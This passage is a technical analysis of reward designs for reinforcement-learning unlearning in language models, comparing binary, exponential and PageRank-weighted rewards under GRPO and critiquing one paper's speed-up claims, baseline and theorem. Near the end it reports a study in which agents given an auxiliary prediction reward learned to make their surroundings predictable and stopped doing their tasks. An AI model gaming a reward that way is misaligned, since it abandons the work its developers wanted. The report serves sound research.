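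The exponential reward also changes what happens once an answer passes. Suppose one answer is clean and the other seven have 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 leaks. The binary reward would give all seven −0.38. Under the exponential reward, the clean answer gets +2.62, those with two or more leaks get between −0.39 and −0.44, and the answer with one leak gets −0.03, so the update leaves it almost unchanged.

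Counting violations doesn't help if every answer in a group has the same count. A question about Stephen King's first novel may get eight one-line answers that each name King once and *Carrie* once. They all have m = 2, so the exponential reward gives them the same score and the group is inactive. Long answers are more likely to differ in their counts, so the exponential reward probably helps most with open questions such as "Tell me about Stephen King".

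### The PageRank reward

To the exponential reward, all items on the forget list are equal. If the list contains both "Stephen King" and "Maine", the state where he lives, a mention of either costs the same. The second reward gives each item a weight, which the program works out once before training:

1. A sentence encoder, which is a model that turns a phrase into a list of numbers, processes every item on the forget list. Related phrases get similar lists, and a measure called cosine similarity expresses how close two of them are, with 1 as the maximum.
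2. Each item becomes a point in a graph. The program links it to the k items most similar to it, provided that their similarity is at least 0.5, and the similarity becomes the strength of the link.
3. Personalised PageRank scores the points. PageRank is the method that Google first used to rank web pages. It imagines a walker who moves around the graph. At each step the walker follows a link with probability 0.85, favouring strong links, and otherwise jumps back to the target. An item's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.
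4. The program rescales the scores to weights between 0 and 1. If it divides them all by the largest, the target itself normally has a weight of 1.

The scores s satisfy s = 0.85·Tᵀs + 0.15·e, where T is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one item to another, and e is 1 for the target and 0 for every other item.

Suppose, for example, that a list contains "Stephen King", "The Shining" and "Maine". King has a similarity of 0.9 with *The Shining* and 0.6 with Maine, while *The Shining* and Maine are too dissimilar to be linked. When the walker follows a link from King, it goes to *The Shining* 60% of the time and to Maine 40% of the time. Both of these link only to King. *The Shining* therefore scores 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51 times as much as King, and Maine 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34 times as much, so the three weights are 1, 0.51 and 0.34.

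To score an answer, the program adds up the weights of the items that appear in it and subtracts the total P from 1:

r(y) = clip(1 − P, 0, 1)

Here "clip" turns any negative result into 0. With the three weights above, an answer that mentions only Maine gets a reward of 0.66, one that mentions only *The Shining* gets 0.49, one that mentions both gets 0.15, and one that names King gets 0.

Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues illustrate the benefit of weighting with two answers that each contain two forbidden items. In the first answer, both items are central to the target and have weights of 0.9, so P = 1.8 and the reward is 0. In the second, both are peripheral and have weights of 0.1, so P = 0.2 and the reward is 0.8. The exponential reward is the same for both answers. They report it as about 0.14, which corresponds to τ = 1. At their default of τ = 0.5, it would be 0.018.

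The PageRank reward registers only whether an item is present. An answer that names *The Shining* six times loses no more reward than one that names it once, whereas the exponential reward would count six violations. The authors consider the PageRank reward more informative than the exponential one, but it discards the number of repetitions.

Clipping discards more when the target has a weight of 1, because every answer that names King then earns 0, whatever else it contains. Answers to questions about King will often repeat his name, and if all eight in a group do so, the group is inactive, as it was under the binary reward. In the worked group above, the exponential reward would still give the best answer a higher reward than the others. Training with the unmodified PageRank weights nevertheless reduced leakage about as much as the exponential reward did, so either enough answers left out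 the name or the program scales the weights in some other way.

Anyone with the same encoder can recompute the weights, so the reward is still verifiable in the paper's sense. But similarity to a person's name is a rough guide to how much harm a leak would do. A private person's home address could be the item they most want removed, even though the encoder may give it a low similarity to their name. If its similarity to every other item is below 0.5, it has no links, so the walker never reaches it and its weight is 0.

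### Spreading the weight

PageRank tends to concentrate the weight on a few items. The walker returns to the target at 15% of steps, so the target always holds at least 15% of the total score. The score that flows outwards shrinks at every link and divides among the neighbours, so little reaches distant items.

Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues used a list of 61 phrases for Stephen King, in which the top five held 34% of the weight. They say that a few items capture the vast majority of the weight, which overstates the imbalance, although five equal shares would come to only 8%. King has the largest weight, followed by *The Shining* and *The Stand*. He holds at least 15%, so the next four items share at most 19% and average less than a third of his weight. The two central items at 0.9 in their example are therefore weighted more heavily than this list would support, unless one of them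 is King.

Once the model has stopped naming the main items, the penalties for the remaining leaks may be too small to provide a signal. GRPO's rescaling removes much of this problem. If the only leaks in a group have a weight of 0.02, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards scales their penalties up to full size.

The main problem arises in groups that mix minor and serious leaks. Suppose one answer is clean, six mention an item with a weight of 0.02, and one names King. The rewards are 1 for the clean answer, 0.98 for each of the six, and 0 for the one that names King. The corresponding advantages are +0.43, +0.37 and −2.65, so GRPO would reinforce the six minor leaks almost as strongly as the clean answer.

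To spread the weight more evenly, the authors tried several ways of converting PageRank scores into weights. For the three-item list they would give the following:

| Item | Divided by the largest score | Softmax (temperature 1) | Linear | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen King | 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| *The Shining* | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Maine | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

Softmax replaces each score s with exp(s/T), where T is the temperature, and divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1. The ratio between two weights depends on the difference between their scores, and on a long list most of these differences are small. Items that the walker never reaches score 0 but still get a positive weight, because exp(0) is 1. Since no single item has a weight of 1, an answer that names only King earns 0.59 in this example, so a group in which every answer names him can be active.

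The softmax temperature determines how much the weights are flattened, but the paper's list of settings omits it. A low temperature would sharpen the differences between weights. At a temperature of 1, the weights on a list of 61 items would be nearly equal, and the reward would be little more than a count of the distinct items present. The method's advantage would then owe little to the semantic graph. The paper's plot for King shows differences between the softmax weights, which suggests a lower temperature.

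The linear variant uses only the order of the items and spaces the weights evenly from 1 down to 0, so the size of the gaps between their scores has no effect. The last item has a weight of 0, so the model can mention it without penalty. In related variants, the weights fall exponentially with rank.

Argmax puts all the weight on the item with the highest score, normally the target's name. This makes it a binary reward with a one-item forget list, so a model could describe King's novels without penalty as long as it didn't name him. In the tests, argmax produced the least forgetting, while softmax produced the most and became the authors' default.

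### Rewards for single tokens

Both new rewards still give a whole answer a single number, which GRPO applies to every token in it. In the worked group, the best answer contained two forbidden items, and its advantage of +2.61 makes those items more likely along with the words around them. The hope is that the model will progress from answers with two forbidden items to answers with one and then none, but along the way it learns to repeat some of what it should forget.

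Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, score each token separately. In their example, "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the last word reveals the fact. Their method, KARU (Knowledge Association Reinforcement Unlearning), uses name-recognition software to find such words in the data about the target. During training, KARU gives these tokens a reward of −1 and tokens that belong to a refusal +1. It reverses the signs for questions the model should continue to answer.

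The numbers come from a simplified derivation. Ideally, the trained model would predict each token with the same probability as a reference model that had never seen the forgotten data. Minimising the KL divergence between the two leads to an update in which each token has the reward

−log(π_θ/π_ref)

where π_θ is its probability under the current policy and π_ref its probability under the reference. No such reference model exists, so Xu and colleagues keep only the sign. A model that had never read about King would be less likely to write "Carrie", hence −1. The +1 for refusals has a weaker basis. The authors take it from earlier work that treats refusal as the desired behaviour, but a model without the knowledge might just as well guess.

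Their update rule multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own reward, so "Carrie" would become less likely even if all eight answers contained it. Neither the exponential nor the PageRank reward can do this when the answers are otherwise alike.

Xu and colleagues added the token reward to RULE, which scores whole answers, and tested the combination on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. With GRPO, the average RWKU forget score fell from 32.5 to 25.6 (out of 100), and the score for neighbouring knowledge fell from 71.9 to 70.4. With PPO, the forget score fell less, from 30.3 to 27.7, and the model leaked more under adversarial questions, where its score rose from 34.2 to 39.0. They did not compare the token reward with the exponential or PageRank rewards. They started from a model they had already fine-tuned to refuse, so the experiment doesn't show how well token rewards work when every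 answer leaks at the start.

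## How much slower the binary reward proceeds

Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues compared the binary, exponential and PageRank rewards in July 2026. The binary runs are the repeat of PURGE described earlier, on Phi-3 Mini with 20 people from RWKU. The exponential and PageRank runs used the same settings: groups of eight, a KL weight of 0.001 and at most 1,500 training steps.

The paper reports progress as the percentage by which the forget scores have dropped below the unmodified model's. It doesn't give the calculation, but averaging the relative drops on the three kinds of forget probe reproduces its final figures to within about 0.2 points.

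After 100 steps, PageRank with softmax weights had improved on the unmodified model by 25.2%, compared with 13.3% for the binary reward. PageRank-softmax reached 37.1% by step 500. The binary reward took all 1,500 steps to reach that level, and by then PageRank-softmax was at 40.2%.

| Reward, after 1,500 steps | Fill-in-the-blank ↓ | Question answering ↓ | Adversarial ↓ | Neighbour, blanks ↑ | Neighbour, questions ↑ | Utility ↑ |
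|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.657 | 0.539 | 0.629 | 0.604 | 0.537 | 0.50 |
| Binary | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.408 | 0.458 | 0.504 | 0.51 |
| Exponential, τ = 0.5 | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.417 | 0.474 | 0.495 | 0.51 |
| PageRank, plain | 0.397 | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.477 | 0.453 | 0.51 |
| PageRank, linear | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.416 | 0.456 | 0.479 | 0.51 |
| PageRank, softmax | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.473 | 0.498 | 0.51 |

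The utility column averages the scores for general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and factual recall. On each of these tests the five trained models score within 0.01 of one another, so the choice of reward made no visible difference to general ability. The paper reports a largest shift of 0.014 from the unmodified model, but its table shows truthfulness falling by about 0.02 and factual recall rising by about 0.03.

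### Where the threefold speed-up comes from

The headline claim is that the new rewards reach similar forgetting "up to 3× faster". That figure comes from the number of steps needed to reach 37.1%, which was 1,500 for the binary reward and 500 for PageRank-softmax.

In the abstract, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues also write that both new rewards "consistently outperform the binary setting". In the table, however, the exponential reward finished slightly behind binary on all three forget probes. Its final improvement was 35.1%, so it never reached 37.1% and has no speed-up at that level. It may have led earlier in training, but the paper plots its curve without giving early figures.

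For PageRank-softmax, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on where on the learning curve one measures it. The curve rose 25.2 points in the first 100 steps but only 3.1 in the last 1,000, or more than 300 steps per point. If the binary runs had ended one point higher, at 38.1%, PageRank-softmax would have reached that level at about step 820, assuming a straight line between its two reported values, for a speed-up of 1.8. One point corresponds to only about 0.006 in the average forget score.

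The figures for step 100 are better evidence. The curves are still steep there, and PageRank-softmax leads by 11.9 points, nearly four times its final lead. The gap in average forget score is about 0.07, compared with 0.02 at the end. If this result holds up, a developer who can run only 100 steps would gain a lot from PageRank-softmax, while one who trains for 1,500 would gain little.

The step-100 figures also show that training with the binary reward never stalled in this experiment. An improvement of 13.3% in 100 steps requires a fair number of groups to have been active from the start. The comparison therefore measures how much a graded reward helps a model that already passes sometimes, which is an easier case than a model whose every answer leaks.

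These comparisons are measured in training steps, and the paper gives no running times. Steps are probably a fair proxy for compute, because sampling completions takes far more of it than scoring them, but a reward that led to longer completions would use more compute per step.

### Only one PageRank variant beat the binary reward

Plain PageRank and its linear variant roughly tied with the binary reward. By the same calculation as before, they improved on the unmodified model by 37.1% and 36.5%, compared with 36.9% for binary. Plain PageRank did worse than binary on blanks and slightly better on questions and adversarial probes. The linear variant matched binary to three decimals on blanks and questions and did slightly worse on adversarial probes.

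A likely reason is that clipping at 0 leaves both variants without a signal when all eight answers name the person. PageRank-softmax can still rank such answers.

The paper explains the result differently, arguing that semantic weighting helps because it directs training towards the most informative violations first. But plain PageRank has much more unequal weights than the softmax version, and it did not improve on the binary reward. Softmax improved the result by making the weights more even.

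Argmax, in effect a binary reward with a one-item list, scored 0.467 on blanks. PURGE, which applies the binary reward to the full list, scored 0.095 lower. Replacing the binary reward with PageRank-softmax lowered the score by a further 0.026. On this probe, what the list covered mattered much more than how finely the reward graded violations.

Nobody can tell from these runs whether the semantic graph contributes anything at all. PageRank-softmax differs from binary both in having intermediate values and in having semantic weights. It differs from the exponential reward in three ways: the penalty follows a straight line, repeats don't count, and items have different weights. The missing control is a straight-line reward in which all items weigh the same,

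r(y) = 1 − d/n

where d is the number of different forbidden items in the answer and n is the length of the list. It needs no encoder and no graph. If it did as well as PageRank-softmax, the gain would come from grading alone. A second useful control would keep the softmax weights but shuffle them among the items at random. The paper has neither.

### How much of the difference could be noise

The final scores for the binary and PageRank-softmax rewards differ by 0.026 on blanks, 0.015 on questions and 0.018 on adversarial probes. These scores vary far more from person to person, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.21.

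The gap between the rewards is largest on the blanks. If the two sets of 20 scores there were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05, twice the difference itself. They are presumably not independent, because a person who is hard to forget under one reward is probably hard to forget under the other. Comparing the rewards person by person would remove that shared variation, but for the gap to reach two standard errors, the scores under the two rewards would need a correlation of about 0.94 across people. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues publish only the separate means and spreads, so the correlation is unknown.

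They also don't mention repeating runs with different random seeds. GRPO samples its own training data, so two runs with the same reward and the same person can go differently, especially early on, when a single lucky completion can produce a strong update. Without repeats, we can't tell how far apart two binary runs would have ended up.

Selection may also have inflated PageRank-softmax's lead. The paper compares seven versions of PageRank: plain, softmax, linear, argmax and three in which the weights fall exponentially with rank. The winner was chosen using the same 20 people and probes that were then used to compare it with binary. The best of several noisy results usually looks better than it really is. If all seven versions were equally good and each average forget score had a random error of 0.015, the best one would appear about 0.020 better than its true value, which is PageRank-softmax's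 entire final lead. This somewhat overstates the effect, because argmax did badly and the seven clearly aren't equally good. Testing the winner on 20 new people would have avoided this bias.

The exponential reward had a similar advantage, because its decay constant was the best of six on the forget probes, but it still did worse than the binary reward.

However, PageRank-softmax had the lowest average on all three probes, and its lead at step 100 is much too large for selection of this size to explain. The early advantage seems more likely than not to be real, but the evidence for a better end point is weak.

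### Doubts about the baseline

The scores of the unmodified model also make the percentages less reliable. RWKU reports fluency and membership inference as sums over all the people in the test. In the July paper, fluency is about 132 for every trained model but only 33.8 for the unmodified one. The membership scores are about −40 for the trained models and −10 for the unmodified one. Unlearning doesn't make a model four times as fluent, and in the original paper Zaradoukas and colleagues gave a fluency of 133.6 for the same unmodified model.

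The simplest explanation is that the July baseline covers about five people instead of 20. If so, its forget and neighbour scores are also averages over about five people, and every "improvement over base" compares two different sets of people.

The original paper's baseline scores of 0.483, 0.523 and 0.601 suggest how large the effect could be. Measured against them, the July binary runs would have improved by about 28% and PageRank-softmax by about 32%, instead of 37% and 40%. The apparent harm to neighbouring knowledge would also shrink, since the binary reward's neighbour score on blanks is 0.146 below the July baseline but only 0.04 below the original one. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues attribute the fall to the usual trade-off between forgetting and retaining because it appears with every reward, but a baseline from the wrong set of people would produce the same pattern.

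Changing the baseline can't explain everything, though. On a truthfulness test unrelated to the people to be forgotten, the unmodified model scores 0.554 in July and 0.348 in the original paper. The trained models' scores shift by a similar amount between the two, so the scoring or the questions probably changed as well.

The comparison between rewards mostly holds because they all share the same baseline. PageRank-softmax would still be ahead at step 100 and need far fewer steps than the binary reward to reach a given score.

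### The convergence theorem

The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect this order. According to its theorem, the number of training iterations T needed to reach a given level of forgetting behaves as follows:

- Binary: T ∝ d / (p(1 − p))
- Exponential: T ∝ τ² · d
- PageRank: T ∝ d

Here p is the pass probability and d is how hard the target is to forget. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues conclude that, "under reasonable assumptions" about the violations, the PageRank reward is the fastest and the binary reward is the slowest.

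The proof is a sketch that assumes the size of an update is proportional to the mean absolute advantage, which it takes to be √(p(1 − p)) for the binary reward, σ_C/τ for the exponential reward and σ_P for the PageRank reward. Here σ_C is the standard deviation of the match counts and σ_P is that of the weighted penalties. Squaring and inverting these expressions gives the three formulas, provided that σ_C and σ_P are absorbed into d.

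The last two expressions describe the spread of the *rewards*. GRPO divides by this spread when it turns rewards into advantages, but the proof leaves out this step.

For the exponential reward, one can follow the cancellation in two lines. If τ is large compared with the differences between match counts, the curve is nearly straight around the mean count μ:

exp(−m/τ) ≈ a · (1 − (m − μ)/τ), with a = exp(−μ/τ)

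The mean reward is then a and the standard deviation is aσ_C/τ. Subtracting the first and dividing by the second gives

A ≈ −(m − μ)/σ_C

which contains no τ. The earlier example of eight leaking answers, with 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 8 matches, shows this in numbers. With τ = 10 the mean absolute advantage is 0.82, and with τ = 100 it is also 0.82. The theorem would have the second setting take 100 times as many iterations.

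As τ shrinks toward zero, the τ² formula gives a training time that also approaches zero. But a very small τ gives a clean answer a reward of 1 and every other answer practically 0, which is the binary reward, and the theorem also says that this reward is the slowest. The straight-line approximation breaks down long before τ gets that small. In the paper's tests, the model forgot less with τ = 0.1 than with τ = 0.5.

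The formulas don't produce the claimed order at the default setting. With τ = 0.5, τ² is 0.25, so if the constants are equal, the exponential reward should be four times as fast as PageRank. It would be slower only if τ were above 1. In the experiment, the exponential reward at τ = 0.5 ended up behind the other two rewards.

A lemma in the same appendix bounds the variance of the advantages by the variance of the reward divided by σ². But σ² is the variance of the reward, so the bound is always 1 and can't be used to rank rewards.

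For large groups, the binary formula is correct up to a factor of 2, because the mean absolute advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)). When the model passes half the time (p = 0.5), this equals 1, the highest value any reward can reach after the rescaling, so no reward does better than the binary one by the theorem's measure. The model may still learn more at that point from a graded reward, which scores minor and serious leaks differently, but the size of the advantages doesn't reflect that.

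### What grading changes, early and late

The proof sketch relies mainly on the binary reward's signal fading late in training. According to the paper, graded rewards keep their signal at that stage because the number of violations still varies.

Grading does almost nothing to solve that problem. All three rewards give 1 to a clean answer, so a group of eight clean answers is inactive under any of them. At p = 0.99, this happens 92% of the time. Most of the remaining groups contain seven clean answers and one leak. Such a group has only two reward values, so after rescaling, its advantages are the same as under the binary reward, no matter how many forbidden items the leak contains.

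Grading does help at the start, when most groups contain only leaks. If q_k is the probability that an answer gets the k-th possible reward value, then

P(inactive) = Σ q_k^G

The binary reward has two values, so the sum is the formula p^G + (1 − p)^G from before. A graded reward splits the share of failing answers into several smaller shares, which become tiny when raised to the eighth power. Suppose that 1% of answers are clean and the other 99% are spread evenly over one to five matches. Then 92% of groups of eight are inactive under the binary reward, compared with about one in 85,000 under the exponential reward.

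The benefit is smaller when most failing answers have the same match count. If 90% of the answers to some question name exactly two forbidden items, all eight answers in a group will do so 43% of the time. Semantic weights may help here if the answers name different items.

This part of the theory requires no assumption about τ or the size of the advantages. It also fits the results for PageRank-softmax, whose lead was large at step 100 but small at step 1,500, because a reward that helps mainly by providing a learning signal in all-fail groups should help most while such groups are common.

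The exponential reward fits this explanation less well. It can also rank eight leaking answers, yet it ended below the binary reward, so keeping groups active evidently isn't enough to improve the final result. Each extra active group pushes the model towards the least bad of its answers, which may still be a leak. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues don't report the share of active groups under each reward, which would show how much of the early lead came from this mechanism, although GRPO already computes the rewards for every group.

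### Other comparisons

As of October 2026 there appears to be no independent replication of the July result. Balbastre and colleagues cite it as showing that denser rewards can speed up convergence, but they didn't set out to test this. Their experiment, published shortly after the July result, compares a binary word-matching reward with a graded one in which a language model judges each answer. The two rewards differ in what they measure as well as in how finely they grade it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of grading on speed.

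Other work on unlearning assumes that a richer signal is worth having. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), for example, trains a model with PPO and a score for how likely an answer is to derive from the data to be forgotten. A logarithmic transformation turns this score into a graded reward that penalizes answers more heavily the more confidently the method traces them to that data. The stated purpose is to suppress those answers quickly. However, PPO doesn't compare answers within a group, so an all-fail group has no special significance there, and a gain in speed under PPO would be weak evidence of a similar gain under GRPO.

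In image generation, sparsity refers instead to when the reward arrives. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture over many small steps and typically receives a reward only when the picture is finished. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* describes a predictor that estimates the final reward from the noisy, half-finished picture, so that each step gets its own feedback. This helps show which steps deserve credit. The exponential and PageRank rewards don't divide credit this way, since they give one number to the whole answer. Xu and colleagues note that most reinforcement-learning methods for unlearning share this limitation.

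Off-policy replay can also save computation without changing the reward. *Replay What Matters* (2026) adds it to RULE, so the model learns from stored answers as well as fresh samples. In principle this could help with a binary reward too, because the model could reuse one rare clean answer in several later updates. However, RULE first fine-tunes the model to refuse, so its reinforcement learning doesn't start from a model that answers every question about the target.

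## How steep the penalty should be

The exponential reward performed slightly worse than the binary one, even though it can rank eight answers that all leak. This may be because it gives partial credit to answers that still contain forbidden names. The decay constant τ controls how much credit they get. A clean answer earns 1, while an answer with one violation earns 0.82 at τ = 5, 0.135 at τ = 0.5 and 0.00005 at τ = 0.1.

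A large τ makes the penalty mild. Answers with two and six violations then get clearly different rewards, which is useful when every answer leaks, but an answer with one violation scores only slightly below an answer with none. A small τ widens that last gap to almost the full reward range, but it also puts the rewards of all leaking answers close together near 0.

### When training reinforces a leak

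GRPO makes an answer more likely whenever its reward is above the group's average. Suppose a group of eight contains one clean answer, six answers with one violation each, and one answer with six violations. Their advantages depend on τ as follows:

| Reward | Clean answer | Each one-leak answer | Six-leak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| τ = 0.1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
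| τ = 0.25 | +2.65 | −0.37 | −0.43 |
| τ = 0.5 | +2.62 | −0.31 | −0.77 |
| τ = 1 | +2.34 | −0.13 | −1.56 |
| τ = 2 | +1.72 | +0.08 | −2.23 |
| τ = 5 | +1.18 | +0.22 | −2.51 |

At τ = 5, the single very bad answer pulls the average reward down to 0.78. The one-leak answers get 0.82, so the update makes them more likely, including the forbidden names they contain. The six of them together have an advantage of +1.33, compared with +1.18 for the clean answer, so over half of the upward push goes to answers that leak. At τ = 0.5, the average is 0.23 and the one-leak answers get only 0.135, so the update makes them less likely. In this group, their advantage changes sign at a τ of about 1.5.

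The clean answer has the highest advantage at every setting, so even at τ = 5 training should shift probability from one-leak answers to clean ones. The shift is slower there because the difference between their advantages is 0.96, compared with 2.92 at τ = 0.5. Training could stall if the model starts giving only one-leak answers before it learns to give clean ones, because a group in which all eight answers have exactly one violation is inactive.

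How small must τ be to rule out reinforcing a leak? If a group of eight has one clean answer and the best leaking answer earns x, the average reward is at least (1 + x)/8. The leaking answer is below that average whenever x is less than 1/7. For an answer with one violation, this means

τ < 1/ln 7 ≈ 0.51

At τ = 0.5, a single clean answer gives every leaking answer in the group a negative advantage. One clean answer raises the average less in a larger group, so the limit on τ falls to 0.37 for groups of 16 and 0.29 for groups of 32. If a group has no clean answer, its least leaky answer gets a positive advantage at any τ, unless all the answers tie.

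### What the sweep found

Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues tried six values of τ: 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Forgetting was weak at 0.1 and improved substantially up to 0.5, where all three forget probes scored lowest and utility was highest. From 1 upwards, the fill-in-the-blank and adversarial scores gradually got worse again. They don't report the same worsening for direct questions.

Their explanation for the decline, that a lenient reward puts too little pressure on forbidden content, is only partly right, because GRPO's rescaling keeps the advantages large however mild the penalty is. As τ grows without limit, the advantages in the group above approach +0.87 for the clean answer, +0.29 for each one-leak answer and −2.60 for the six-leak answer. The update is still strong, but it mostly steers the model away from the worst answer and does much less to favour the clean one.

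The best value in the sweep is also just below 0.51, the limit for groups of eight. This may be a coincidence, since the neighboring values tested were 0.25 and 1, too far apart to locate an optimum precisely. If the limit does matter, a smaller τ should work best for groups of 32.

The sweep covers only Phi-3 Mini, and 0.5 might not suit a different model, answer length or forget list. Longer answers usually contain more violations, and if every count doubles, τ has to double too for the rewards to stay the same. If the forget list includes both "Stephen King" and "King", a plain text search counts one mention of the full name as two violations, which has the same effect as halving τ.

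The weak result at τ = 0.1 is harder to explain. The paper attributes it to sparsity, because the reward is nearly binary at that setting. But the binary reward, which is at least as sparse, did slightly better than τ = 0.5 in the paper's main comparison. If τ = 0.1 behaves like the binary reward, it should have done about as well. Random variation between runs could account for the discrepancy.

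### The constant that can erase a small reward

Whether τ = 0.1 behaves like the binary reward depends on the small constant that GRPO software adds to the standard deviation. The constant has little effect when the standard deviation is much larger, but at τ = 0.1 an answer with two violations earns only exp(−20), or about 0.000000002.

The earlier group of eight leaking answers had 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 8 violations. At τ = 0.1, the best answer would have an advantage of 2.65 with exact arithmetic and no constant. The table shows how much of that advantage remains with three different constants, and what advantage the best answer would have if every answer in the group had one violation fewer.

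| Constant | Best answer has two violations | Best answer has one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.17 | 2.64 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.002 | 2.48 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00002 | 0.35 |

With a constant of 10⁻⁴, the group with at least two violations per answer is effectively inactive, as it would be under the binary reward. At τ = 0.5, the same constant would only lower the advantage of this group's best answer from 2.61 to 2.56.

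All three constants are in use: Zaradoukas and colleagues use the smallest in the original PURGE paper, and Balbastre and colleagues use the largest in their experiments. The follow-up's formula for the advantage has no constant, although its experiments use PURGE's default settings. Published formulas and released code sometimes differ on such details, so the constant used in the sweep is unconfirmed. If it was 10⁻⁸, a group whose best answer had one violation still produced a full-strength update at τ = 0.1, and the reward was less sparse than its authors suggest.

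### Whether a mild penalty changes the final policy

A mild penalty might only slow training down, or it might leave the model with a worse policy however long training continues. The standard theory of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty offers a way to tell these apart. It considers the policy π that maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. At the optimum, the two terms balance for every answer y:

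π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

An answer that earns more becomes exponentially more likely than it was under the reference, and a small β strengthens the effect. A clean answer has a reward of 1 and a one-leak answer has exp(−1/τ). Compared with clean answers, the optimum therefore multiplies the probability of one-leak answers by

exp( −(1 − e^(−1/τ)) / β )

With PURGE's β of 0.001, this factor is below 10⁻⁷⁸ even at τ = 5. No realistic starting model leaks often enough for a noticeable number of violations to remain, so in theory a mild penalty changes the course of training but not its end result.

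A larger β, which keeps the model closer to the reference, changes how steep the penalty should be. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04, as did Balbastre and colleagues in their unlearning experiments with other rewards. The last column below assumes that the reference model gives a clean answer 1% of the time and otherwise leaks exactly once.

| τ | Factor at β = 0.04 | Leaking answers at the optimum |
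|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0000000004 | practically none |
| 1 | 0.0000001 | about 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.011 | 52% |

At τ = 5, the factor of about 1% applies to answers that were 99 times as common as clean ones, so the optimal policy would still leak in about half of its answers. More training wouldn't help, because the KL penalty for moving further from the reference would outweigh the small gain in reward.

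GRPO doesn't optimise exactly this objective. It divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation, which makes the KL penalty weaker relative to the reward. In the example behind the table, every answer has either no violations or one. A group with only two reward values has the same advantages whatever the gap between them, so GRPO would train the model in the same way at τ = 5 as at τ = 0.5. The 52% is therefore far too pessimistic for ordinary GRPO. PURGE's published algorithm also departs from the theory because its reference drifts, so the penalty never keeps the model close to its original answers for long.

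By the same reasoning, τ matters under GRPO only when a group has at least three different leak counts, such as the group with a clean answer, six single leaks and a six-leak answer. Such groups are probably most common in the middle of training, when clean answers have begun to appear but some answers still leak heavily. Late in training, most active groups will contain only clean answers and single leaks, so τ will make no difference to them.

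If so, the worse results at large τ probably come from the training path after all. Training lasted at most 1,500 steps, and with a mild penalty, too many of those steps may have reinforced one-leak answers. On some questions, the model may also have become so likely to give such answers that it no longer sampled clean ones.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the standard deviation has drawn criticism for reasons unrelated to unlearning. Hugging Face's training-library documentation, *GRPO Trainer*, explains that the division can bias training according to how difficult each question is. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division and uses the reward minus the group's mean as the advantage. The size of an update then depends directly on the raw rewards.

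For the exponential reward, this turns τ into a setting for the strength of the signal as well as its shape:

| Answer | τ | Advantage with division | Advantage without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two violations, the best of eight leaking answers | 0.5 | +2.61 | +0.015 |
| Two violations, the best of eight leaking answers | 5 | +1.62 | +0.23 |
| One violation, in the group with one clean answer | 0.5 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
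| One violation, in the group with one clean answer | 5 | +0.22 | +0.04 |

Without the division, when all eight answers leak, the best one gets fifteen times as much reinforcement at τ = 5 as at τ = 0.5. When one answer is clean, it gets +0.77 at τ = 0.5, about 50 times as much as the best answer gets when all eight leak. The model would therefore learn very little from a strict penalty until clean answers appeared. A higher learning rate wouldn't restore the balance, because it scales every update by the same factor.

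A mild penalty would keep the signal in all-fail groups, but it would still reinforce single leaks in the mixed group, because dividing an advantage by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Leaving out the division therefore makes τ harder to choose. Hugging Face also describes a compromise that subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps the overall size of the updates stable, but all-fail groups would still count for much less than groups with a clean answer.

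The calculation of the KL optimum also fits this version of GRPO much better, so the model could leak often with τ = 5 and β = 0.04. But developers who choose Dr. GRPO may not use a KL penalty. The recommended settings in verl, another training library, turn it off, and Hugging Face's default for GRPO is β = 0. Without the penalty, a policy that gives only clean answers is optimal for every τ.

There is some evidence that the division can do harm. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. The agents earned 10 points for completing a task and a small extra reward for getting better at predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the variation in reward came from the extra reward, and GRPO scaled it up to the usual size. The advantages were about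 equally large whether Wang weighted the extra reward at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. All three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less, because the agents had learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of doing the tasks. Removing only the division brought performance back to the level of agents trained without the extra reward.

That extra reward was for something other than the task, whereas an answer with fewer violations is closer to what the developer of an unlearning method wants. The same amplification that ruined Wang's agents makes the exponential reward useful when every answer in a group fails. But it amplifies any difference between the answers, including one between five leaks and six that has little to do with learning to avoid the subject.

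### Tightening the penalty during training

A mild penalty is most useful before clean answers appear and a strict one is better afterwards, so a developer could start with a large τ and lower it as training proceeds. As of October 2026, no published work appears to have tested this in unlearning. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues mention adaptive rewards only as future work.

The closest test comes from document parsing, in which a model converts images of text, tables and formulas into machine-readable form. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DocPO*, started from graded rewards between 0 and 1 and raised them to a power γ that increased during training:

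γ = 1 + 8 · (1 − exp(−s/T))

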